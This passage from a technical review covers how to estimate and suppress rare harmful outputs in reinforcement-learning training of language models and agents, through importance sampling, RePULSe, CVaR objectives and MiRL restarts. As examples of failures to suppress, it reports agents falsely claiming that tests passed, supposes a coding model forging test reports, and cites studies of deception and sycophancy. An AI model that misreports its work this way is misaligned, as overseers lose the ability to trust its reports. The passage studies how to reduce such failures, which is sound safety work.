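Uesato and colleagues got a signal another way, by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand and a simulated car to drive. After about 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of both agents had failed much more often, and the researchers used records of those versions to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then tested the final agents on starts that the network rated as dangerous.

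| Episodes required | Driving, random tests | Driving, guided tests | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate $p$ within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure became much easier than measuring how often failures occur. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in roughly the right proportions.

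The gains depend on the final agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler method was to retest the final agent on the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this found no falls, even though the agent still fell from other starting conditions. Training had evidently fixed those cases without fixing the general fault.

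Uesato and colleagues could choose the starting conditions but not the randomness that followed. The best proposal then samples each start in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. The same rule would apply to a developer who can choose prompts but has to let the policy answer them normally. If one prompt fails once in 100 rollouts and an equally common one fails once in a million, the developer should sample the first prompt 100 times as often as the second, even though it fails 10,000 times as often.

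Earlier work altered the environment directly. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assumed a simulator in which researchers can set the rate of a rare event, such as a broken network link. Their method estimates the value of a fixed policy and moves the event's rate towards the share of that value that comes from the event. They tested it on small random environments with an event probability of one in 1,000. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the standard learning method, even when the standard method got 2,300 simulated steps for each of theirs. In a larger simulation of a telecommunications network connecting ten cities, each link naturally failed about once in 1,460 days. Their method settled on a failure about every 54 days, and its estimates converged much sooner.

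Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, present Accelerated Policy Evaluation, which lets the proposal distribution change at every step of an episode instead of only at the start. The method treats the environment as an adversary that learns to cause accidents. In one test, a simulated car turning left across another car's path had a 1.7 in a million chance of crashing. The adversary learned to cause a crash in 75% of episodes, and Xu and colleagues report that the estimate converged after about 1,000 episodes. Plain sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But over five runs the estimates averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so a single run could show little more than the order of magnitude.

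Corso and colleagues obtained more precise estimates on a simpler task, a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes for 20 time steps. The controller failed about twice in 100,000 attempts. They trained the proposal to make failures more likely, using a policy gradient, a method also used to train language models. With 50,000 samples, the typical error was about 100% for plain sampling and 10% to 11% for the best versions of their method. Adding a learned baseline made the results worse, probably because the network had to predict values smaller than the failure rate. In early tests the method also failed when each action had many dimensions, so these results may not carry over easily to larger systems.

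### Missed failures and uneven weights

A proposal that misses one kind of failure usually gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Suppose $p$ is one in 10,000, split equally between two kinds of harmful output. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second kind only once in 100,000 rollouts. A sample of 100 rollouts has a 99.9% chance of containing no failures of the second kind. The estimate is then about one in 20,000, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%. About one sample in a thousand does include a failure of the second kind, and its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 5%, 500 times the true value. The estimator is correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

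Corso and colleagues got the same result in practice with a pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right. With continuous pushes and a single proposal, their method tended to find only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, and varied by only about two percentage points over ten runs. With two proposals, which learned to specialise in different directions, the average was only 4% too low. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a version of the cross-entropy method caused crashes more often than their own method did. Yet its estimates of the crash probability were close to zero in every run, even at an intersection where the true probability was 6.3%. Xu and colleagues suspect it had concentrated on a subset of the possible crashes.

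A sample that misses the large weights also has a small measured variance, so that variance does not reliably reveal the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using it to decide when to stop sampling. A partial safeguard, *defensive importance sampling*, draws some rollouts from the original policy. If half come from the policy, no weight can exceed 2, which limits how much a previously missed failure can distort the estimate when it appears. However, the rollouts from the policy find rare failures no faster than ordinary sampling does. Corso and colleagues saw no benefit from this safeguard, and they attribute this partly to the original distribution never producing a failure in their samples.

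Long outputs create a further difficulty, because the weight of an output is the product of a ratio for every token. Small differences at each token can multiply into enormous differences between whole outputs, and a few rollouts then dominate the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the number of samples required is roughly

$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q)\big),$$

provided the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. Substantially fewer samples are likely to give a wrong answer, and substantially more are enough. If the proposal is just the policy, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$ and the formula gives $1/p$, as expected.

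Their theory also covers estimates of ordinary averages over a whole distribution, not just its failures. Suppose tosses of a fair coin are used to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. This takes about 7 samples if each sample is a sequence of 100 tosses, and about 560 million if each is a sequence of 1,000. For the longer sequences, a calculation based on the variance would give $10^{17}$, which is far too pessimistic. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to rare, very large weights, which dominate the variance but have less influence on the KL divergence because it averages the logarithms of the weights.

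The required sample size does not always grow exponentially. Chatterjee and Diaconis also considered random paths between opposite corners of an $n$-by-$n$ grid. The proposal goes up or right with equal probability until it reaches an edge, after which its route is forced. Paths get longer as the grid grows, but the required sample size grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, because the proposal differs from the target only in the distribution of when paths reach the edge. For a language model, this suggests changing the probabilities of as few tokens as possible. If one unlikely early token decides whether an answer is harmful, a proposal can raise that token's probability and sample the rest of the answer from the policy. All failures that begin with this token then have the same weight, regardless of length.

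The KL formula can also underestimate the number of samples needed. In the example with two kinds of harmful output, it gives about 220 samples, but the second kind appears only once in 100,000. The condition about clustering does not hold there, because half the policy's failures have a moderate weight and the other half a very large one. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such cases. The estimate becomes reliable only when the number of samples is much larger than the weight divided by $p$ for nearly all of the failures the policy might produce. For the second kind of failure this ratio is 50,000, so the sample must be much larger than that. Producing many failures is therefore necessary for a reliable estimate, but not sufficient.

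Beh and colleagues also worked out a favourable case, a Gaussian distribution whose failures lie beyond a flat boundary. With the best Gaussian proposal, the required number of samples need not grow as the boundary moves further away and $p$ falls. But the proposal must shift in almost exactly the right direction, or the divergence grows without limit. A developer who does not know what the rare failures look like would not know which direction to choose.

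### Less noise, or a different objective

Most of these studies evaluated a finished policy, but Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, used importance sampling to train a policy. Their method alternates between improving the policy with a weighted policy gradient and adjusting the proposal distribution, which controls the simulated environment, to reduce the variance of that gradient.

They tested it on a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were a thousand times larger. An ordinary policy gradient improved on normal episodes but made negligible progress overall. The new method learned to sample the rare episodes about 80% of the time and did much better, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly. When the car could not tell normal episodes from rare ones, the method sampled the rare ones about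 90% of the time. It soon caught up on normal episodes too, because what it learned from the rare ones carried over.

These results are encouraging, but the rare episodes already dominated the objective. They made up 1% of episodes and carried a thousand times the penalty, so they accounted for roughly 90% of the expected penalty if the two kinds of episode were otherwise equally hard. The expected gradient was large, and the ordinary method failed because its estimate of that gradient was too noisy. By contrast, the expected gradient is tiny for a harmful output that has a one-in-a-million probability and receives a reward of 0 instead of 1.

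Importance sampling does not change the expected gradient, because the weights exactly cancel the oversampling. Ciosek and Whiteson state that they aim to optimise average reward more efficiently, and they contrast this with methods that adopt a risk-averse objective. *FIRE*, by Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), also separates oversampling from risk aversion, in a system that places backups in case a server fails. It oversamples server failures in training and uses weights so that the learned policy is still optimal for the true failure rate. A separate algorithm adjusts decisions for users who tolerate more or less risk.

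The table uses the one-parameter policy from earlier to show how much this matters. It assumes 64 rollouts per step, a learning rate of 1 and an initial $p$ of one in a million. The proposal fails half the time with equal weights, and keeps doing so as the policy improves.

| Training | Failures per step | Average change in harmful logit per step | Steps to lower $p$ tenfold | Steps for the next tenfold drop |
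|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00006 | −0.000001 | 9 million | 90 million |
| Importance sampling | 32 | −0.000001 | 9 million | 90 million |
| Importance sampling, penalty 1,000 times larger | 32 | −0.001 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Same proposal, no weights | 32 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |

Importance sampling cuts the relative error of each update from 12,500% to 12.5%, but $p$ falls no faster. Training now samples hundreds of millions of failures before $p$ drops tenfold, and each failure's weight is so small that it has almost no effect.

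Importance sampling of one rare harm does not reduce the gradient noise from other prompts. Because the learning rate applies to every prompt, that remaining noise still limits how far the rate can be raised to speed up training. Raising the learning rate only for the harmful outputs would be equivalent to penalising them more heavily, which changes the objective.

A heavier penalty works much better with importance sampling than without it. Under plain sampling, a penalty of a million would have no effect for thousands of steps, until a single failure caused a very large update. A good proposal spreads the same total change steadily over many small updates. The heavier penalty still does not remove the slowdown. *Tail objectives*, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes, can have the same limitation. If the goal is to improve the average reward of the worst 0.1% of outputs, the gradient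 is 1,000 times larger once $p$ is below 0.1%, but it still shrinks in proportion to $p$.

Leaving out the importance weights has a more drastic effect. If the failures come from the ideal proposal, the average update follows the gradient of $\log p$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the probability of failure. Cutting $p$ from one in a million to one in ten million then improves the objective as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, so the average update no longer shrinks as failures become rarer. Each tenfold drop still takes about 147 sampled failures, as it did under plain sampling, but they now arrive within five steps. Adversarial training that adds bad cases to the training data and penalises them at full strength is closer to this unweighted method than to strict importance sampling.

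Whether the objective should change depends on what the rewards represent. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an ordinary answer is good, and the reward reflects this, then average reward already gives the catastrophe enough weight, and importance sampling is needed only to make the estimate usable. The argument for adversarial training rests on this assumption. Rewards of 0 and 1 instead imply that one catastrophe is worth accepting for one good answer. With such rewards, a developer who wants rare catastrophes to disappear quickly has to count them more heavily, either explicitly by raising the penalty or implicitly by leaving out the importance weights.

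Leaving out the weights also has drawbacks. Training on $\log p$ pushes $p$ down just as hard when $p is already one in a billion, and by then it may be sacrificing helpful answers for a negligible gain in safety. To decide when to stop, the developer needs a separate, properly weighted estimate of $p$. Missed failures are also a more serious problem in training than in estimation. In the example with two kinds of harmful output, unweighted training would soon eliminate the first kind, after which the proposal would produce almost no failures. Unless the penalties happened to carry over to the second kind, $p$ would have fallen only from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

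## Training methods that seek out a model's failures

Leaving out the importance weights keeps the training pressure against a failure from weakening as the failure becomes rarer, but only if training has failures to penalise. One way to get them is to train a second language model to write them. Other ways are to concentrate each update on the worst outputs in a batch or to restart the model just before a mistake it has already made.

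### Training a second model to write bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues call their method RePULSe. It trains a proposal alongside the policy. The proposal is itself a language model, which can start as a copy of the policy, and it learns to approximate the target distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}.$$

Because of the exponential factor, lowering an output's reward by one point multiplies its weight by about 150 when $\kappa = 5$. The factor $\pi_\theta$ keeps the target on outputs that the policy might produce. It also makes the target shift during training, because once one kind of failure becomes rare, the remaining kinds make up more of the target.

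Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw several outputs $y_i$ for each prompt from the proposal $q$.
2. Compute $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\,e^{-\kappa r_i}/q(y_i \mid x)$ for each output, and divide by the sum of these values over the prompt's outputs to get weights $w_i$. Weights of this kind are called *self-normalised*. They introduce some bias but avoid computing the target's normalising constant.
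3. Use the weighted outputs to move the proposal closer to the target.
4. Draw a separate set of outputs from the policy and compute the ordinary REINFORCE update.
5. Add a second term that lowers the log-probability of the proposal's outputs.

The policy's complete update is

$$\hat g = \hat g_{\text{REINFORCE}} - c \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the second term. The weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, not between the proposal and the policy, so this term deliberately changes the objective. Because the weights for a prompt always sum to one, its total strength stays the same even if every output from the proposal is acceptable. In that case most of the penalty falls on the worst of a good set of answers.

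Zhao and colleagues fit the proposal by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma \,\|\, q)$, which is large if the proposal misses outputs that are likely under the target. This discourages the proposal from concentrating on one kind of failure. If all the samples for a prompt were identical, a simpler fitting rule made that output still more likely, and the proposal could get stuck on it. Their final rule subtracts a term that averages to zero, much like a baseline, and cancels the update when the samples are identical.

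Another experiment applied REINFORCE to the bad outputs, with their average reward as the baseline. This gave the mildest bad outputs a positive advantage, and the policy learned to produce them.

### How the penalty behaves as failures become rarer

If the proposal matched the target exactly, the added term would on average follow the gradient of $-c \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-\kappa r}\big]$. In the one-parameter policy, with rewards of 1 and 0, it pushes the harmful logit down by

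$$c\;\frac{p(1-p)(1-e^{-\kappa})}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\kappa}}.$$

When $p$ is small but well above $e^{-\kappa}$, the push is roughly $c$, so $p$ falls tenfold every $2.3/(c\eta)$ steps. Once $p$ falls well below $e^{-\kappa}$, the push is roughly $c\,e^{\kappa}p$, and the $1/t$ slowdown returns. With $\kappa = 10$, this change happens at a failure probability of around one in 22,000. A larger $\kappa$ delays the slowdown but makes the weights more uneven. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with $\kappa$ between 5 and 30 and $c$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

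An alternative that takes less compute is to sample only from the policy and transform the reward, for example to $r - c\,e^{-\kappa r}$. This barely changes high rewards but makes low ones much lower. If RePULSe used the policy as its own proposal, its expected update would be the same as with this transformed reward, except that $c$ would be divided by the average of $e^{-\kappa r}$ on each prompt. That average shrinks as failures become rarer, so RePULSe's penalty per failure grows, while the penalty from a fixed transformation stays the same. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a fixed transformation only makes the penalty harsher and does not remove the slowdown.

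When rewards are graded, the transformation can penalise milder failures as well as the worst ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that subtracts a constant from all rewards below a threshold. A threshold of −3 was better than a threshold of −5 at reducing outputs that scored below −5. They suspect that the penalties on milder failures generalised to the worse ones.

### Experiments with RePULSe

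In the two-token DistilGPT2 experiment, RLOO and PPO soon stalled, but RePULSe kept reducing the probability of the offensive words throughout training. It reached a much lower probability than they did, with nearly the same average reward. However, the average reward was a poor measure of quality here. By the end, the policy typically completed "This man is a" with "member member" or "contributor contributor", which the toxicity classifier scored as harmless.

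Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a strong KL penalty, which kept the answers varied ("good man", "college professor"). RePULSe then produced fewer bad outputs than REINFORCE with a transformed reward, at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

They ran larger experiments on two models, using 20,000 prompts that mixed ordinary requests with ones designed to elicit harm.

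| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as a bad output | below −5 | below −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Random seeds per method | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe samples from two models, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many policy updates as the other methods to equalise the total number of samples. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad outputs, mainly where that share was low. With equal numbers of policy updates, its lead was larger. RePULSe also did better than a version of itself that sampled from the policy instead of a learned proposal, so its benefit came at least partly from finding failures and not only from penalising them more.

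The new objective probably mattered too, especially for Llama. With a KL coefficient of 2, the return-maximising policy lowers the odds of a bad output relative to one scoring ten points higher by a factor of only about 150. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore leave some bad outputs even with perfect sampling.

The failures in these experiments were also only moderately rare. Zhao and colleagues did a second comparison on the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. They chose these fractions because the rewards there were similar to those of the bad outputs, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at roughly those rates. A rate of one in 10,000 is low enough to show a benefit from the learned proposal, but it is a hundred times higher than one in a million.

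RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues took ten held-out prompts and used an automated search to add a ten-token suffix meant to elicit a harmful answer. They then drew 1,000 outputs per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any scored below the threshold. Attacks succeeded less often on models trained with RePULSe, though ten prompts is a small test.

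The results depend on the policy having little left to improve, so that halving its updates does little harm. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, longer training kept helping. RePULSe could then beat the other methods after two passes through the data, but it was far behind what they achieved after four passes.

The proposal must also find some failures before it can learn to produce more. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder with a model that already behaves well. The Llama run drew about 160,000 outputs from the proposal. If failures had a probability of one in a million and near misses earned no extra reward, a proposal that started as a copy of the policy would have had about a 15% chance of producing at least one failure in that run. Graded rewards could guide the proposal before it found a failure, but they could also lead it towards other outputs that score low.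 On harmless questions, the trained proposals tended towards nonsense, because the reward models also give nonsense low scores.

A capable proposal would itself be dangerous, because it is trained to write harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues warn of the damage it could do if somebody stole or released it.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Tail objectives change what the policy maximises and do not need a second language model. The most common is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

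$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r \mid r \le q_\alpha\,\big].$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the reward, the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes fall. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies CVaR to flow models and gives the usual reason for using it, which is that average reward provides too little incentive to improve the worst outcomes.

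With rewards of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is $1 - p/\alpha$ if $p$ is below $\alpha$, and zero otherwise. (When many outcomes tie at the quantile, the average includes only enough of them to make up the fraction $\alpha$.) The table gives the expected push on the harmful logit in the one-parameter policy and compares it with the added term in RePULSe for $\kappa = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, assuming a perfect proposal.

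| $p$ | Average reward | CVaR, worst 1% | RePULSe's added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.069 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 |

Once failures are rarer than $\alpha$, CVaR is equivalent to a penalty $1/\alpha$ times as large. It gives no training signal to reduce failures while they are more common than $\alpha$, because the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes would still all be failures if the failure rate fell slightly.

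The standard way to estimate the CVaR gradient is to draw a batch and keep only the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest rewards. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that $\alpha$ is often between 1% and 5%, so each update discards 95% to 99% of the samples. When failures are rare, the remaining samples are often useless too. In the earlier example, with 4,096 rollouts per step and $p$ of one in 100,000, 96% of steps contain no failure. In those steps, the worst 1% of rollouts all have a reward of 1, so the update is zero. CVaR gives more weight to sampled failures without making failures more likely to be sampled.

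Greenberg and colleagues also identified a problem they call *blindness to success*. In one test, an agent had to cross a maze by a short route or a long one. A guard watched the short route in 20% of episodes and deducted 32 points on average. The long route gave the best results for the worst 5% of episodes. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes went well and were never among the worst 5%, so training discarded them and the agent never learned to prefer the long route.

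Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the agent can learn from successes first. The cross-entropy method also makes dangerous conditions more common, for example by placing the guard more often, and importance weights correct for the changed sampling. They proved that sampling directly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes would reduce the gradient variance to at most $\alpha$ times its original value, enough to make up for the discarded samples. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training used both parts.

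They also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver, with $\alpha$ set to 1%. The combined method lowered the cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% and avoided the occasional accidents that followed ordinary training. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst 1%. However, the danger was not extremely rare, since the leading car had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions and so did it in about 4% of episodes.

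The sampling part requires control over an episode's conditions. For a language model, the closest equivalent is choosing the prompts, which helps with failures on unusual prompts but not with unlikely outputs on ordinary ones.

### Tail objectives for language models

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) adopted the gradual narrowing but not the deliberate sampling. They ran PPO on full batches at first, then on only the outputs with the lowest returns, a share that shrank during training. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity, and measured the results on the most negative or toxic prompts.

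Compared with ordinary training, the non-toxicity score rose from 1.69 to 2.06 on one set of toxic prompts and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. These gains were several times the spread between training runs. On the film reviews, the sentiment score rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but the standard deviations over three runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so that gain is less certain. With GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

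These experiments are weak evidence about rare outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues compared risk levels from 20% to 40%, and the lowest returns in a mixed batch come mostly from the hardest prompts. Their method therefore shifts training towards difficult prompts and does little to find a one-in-a-million answer to an easy prompt. Zhao and colleagues consider the method similar to the version of RePULSe that samples only from the policy.

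Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR separately to the outputs for each prompt, which comes closer to the problem of unlikely outputs. They also avoid ranking the outputs, by using an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - r,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a reward threshold, not the learning rate. A small network learns to predict it for each prompt and risk level $\alpha$ while the policy trains. The policy also receives $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can make the model more or less cautious after training. On most tests, a policy trained with the learned threshold at a single risk level did better than one trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method of selecting the worst outputs.

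Liu and colleagues trained the adjustable policy at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at levels in between, where it performed about as well as separate policies trained for those levels. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The lowest training level covers the worst 10% of outputs, which again are far from rare. Training on the worst 0.1% would bring back the earlier sampling problem, because it would need about 1,000 outputs per prompt to expect one from that tail.

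### Restarting just before a mistake

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, of which only one is harmful. If every rollout starts from the beginning, most of the computation goes to steps that the agent already handles well. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead start rollouts just before a known misbehaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to carry out computer tasks by typing commands.

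The model first ran twice on each of 2,017 tasks. A larger model flagged steps that made failure more likely and replaced them with corrected steps, so that each run could continue and reveal later mistakes. This identified 12,746 mistaken steps. Another model sorted them into types, eight of which made up 52.1% of the mistakes. Examples include claiming without evidence that tests had passed, and retrying a command without fixing the cause of the error.

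Tian and colleagues then picked 80 examples of each type and tried to recreate the situation just before each mistake by rerunning all the earlier commands. They kept the 219 cases in which every command gave exactly the same output as before. In training, the policy continued from each of these points 16 times. A rollout earned a reward only if it completed the task and a judge model found no repeat of the misbehaviour in its first five steps.

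To measure the effect, the researchers collected 20 new starting points for each of four misbehaviours and drew 16 continuations from each. The misbehaviours became 43% to 57% less frequent on average, according to two judge models. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to the other. The agreement between the judges makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to satisfy the one used in training.

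Rewarding only task completion worked less well. TMax-4B, an agent that other researchers had trained this way from the same base model, still made false claims in 22.5% or 28.4% of continuations, depending on the judge.

Training did not reduce one misbehaviour, printing binary files as text, which occurred in about 4% of the original model's continuations and about 5% of the trained model's. A shortage of examples during training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At a rate of 5%, more than half of all groups of 16 contain at least one example, and the run would have contained well over a hundred if the eight types had equal shares of it. The reward may have been partly responsible, since about 42% of groups gave no learning signal because no rollout earned a reward, which usually means the tasks were too hard. Some of the remaining 5% may also be errors by the judges.

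The method resembles splitting, a simulation technique that copies paths that have come partway to a rare event. Suppose an agent reaches a risky situation in one rollout in 1,000 and misbehaves there 30% of the time. The misbehaviour then occurs in 0.03% of rollouts in ordinary training, but in 30% of rollouts that start in the risky situation. Unlike splitting, MiRL does not correct for how rarely the agent reaches that situation, so the penalty keeps its full strength. However, the training directly changes only what the agent does after the restart, not how often it gets into the situation.

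Restarting from a mistake also requires someone to have recorded it at least once. The initial search used about 4,000 rollouts, which would have had a 0.4% chance of including a misbehaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts. Tian and colleagues discarded every type of mistake that made up less than 1% of the total, because they wanted to correct faults that recur across many tasks. They would therefore have dropped a rare and dangerous misbehaviour even if the search had found it. A developer concerned with safety could keep such cases and restart from them.

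### The effect on average performance

A common objection to all these methods is that giving extra weight to bad outcomes makes the model worse on average. With a KL penalty, some loss is unavoidable once training has converged. Zhao and colleagues consider the safest of the policies that maximise average return. If the original model could produce a bad output, so can this policy. Any policy less likely to produce one must have a lower average return, since this policy is already the safest of those with the highest. The argument does not establish how large the loss is, and it does not apply to a policy that is still improving. In their experiments, too strong a penalty on the proposal's outputs reduced average return too much.

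In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, taking the long route prevents the worst losses but can lower the average score. The agent loses an average of 6.4 points per trip to the guard on the short route, and each step deducts one point. The long route therefore has a lower average score if it takes more than about six extra steps.

The language-model experiments gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate policies on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of outputs. They compared the average scores of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of each policy's outputs, where higher scores are better.

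| Task | Worst 20%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 20%, trained on worst 90% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The more cautious policy did much better on the worst 20% in all three tasks. On the worst 80%, which is closer to average performance, it was better at avoiding harm and about equal at avoiding toxicity, but it wrote less positive film reviews. The difference in film reviews is uncertain because the standard deviations were about 0.25. The scores also measure only the quality that the policies were trained to improve, so they might not reflect a loss of helpfulness or fluency.

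Chaudhary and colleagues' method gave better rewards than ordinary training across all prompts, not just the worst, but a possible side effect was that the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. Its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. More cautious settings generally raised both rewards and perplexity.

In MiRL, training on mistakes improved overall performance. The policy completed 51.8% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 47.4% for TMax-4B, and used 35% as many rollouts. Starting from the mistakes contributed 7.9 points, and the judge's verdict on the misbehaviour contributed another 6.5. Tian and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the gain is plausible because they selected mistakes that made the agent fail at its tasks.

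In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) also report improvements in both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods, on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm, with a safety margin for sampling error, and reject the finished model if it fails a separate test. Their results suggest that reducing common harms need not make a model less helpful. They are weak evidence about rare harms, because many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones in the average. If harm occurs once in a million answers, the test data will probably contain no examples, and neither the average nor the safety margin will reflect it.

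Suppressing such a rare harm would noticeably change average performance only if the penalties also changed the model's other answers, or if the reward function gave the harm an enormous negative value.

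## Whether suppression spreads to failures that were never sampled

A language model's outputs share parameters, so penalising one answer can also change the probability of answers that training never sampled. This can lower average performance, but it is also the main hope for removing failures that never come up in training. If the effect is strong and works in the right direction, developers can suppress a one-in-a-million failure by penalising common ones, but if it is weak, the rare failure stays almost as likely however long training lasts. Researchers disagree about this effect more than about any other part of the problem.

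### The optimistic case

Suppose a coding model often says that its tests passed when it has not run them, and once in a million rollouts forges a test report. The optimistic guess is that both behaviours come from one tendency to look successful whether or not the work is done. If so, penalizing the common false claims would weaken that tendency and make forged reports rarer too.

The mathematics of policy gradients makes the guess precise. If training samples an output $y$ and gives it advantage $A$, the log-probability of another output $y'$ changes by about

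$$\eta\, A\; s(y')\cdot s(y),$$

where $s$ is the score and $\eta$ the learning rate. The log-probability of $y$ itself changes by $\eta A \lVert s(y)\rVert^2$. Dividing the first change by the second gives the transfer factor $k$ from the earlier calculation, which is 1 if the related failure falls in proportion to the penalised one and 0 if it does not move. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this kind of influence into three parts: how similar the two examples are to the network, the normalisation that makes probabilities sum to one, and the gap between the model's prediction and the training target. The optimistic case depends on the similarity.

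Some experiments support the idea that suppression spreads. MiRL's penalties on recorded mistakes also reduced the same mistakes at starting points that training had not used. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer, multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. However, both studies looked for the same kind of failure in new situations, and the failures were common enough to count. Neither study shows that penalties on a common failure remove a different and much rarer one.

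### Learning a rare action in a puzzle world

The most detailed evidence on transfer from rare events concerns successes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly how often the models had seen each action. In each game, obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A key normally opens a locked chest, but it fails by chance one time in five. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works but the other tool, such as a hammer, does. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so switching tools is the better choice.

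The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch after two failures, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They trained the models with GRPO, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation, for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. They tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points.

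Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had evidently learned something general, such as "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the models, but they point out that all the rules, including 30 others in the training games, have the same structure. A success on any of them could therefore strengthen a shared mechanism.

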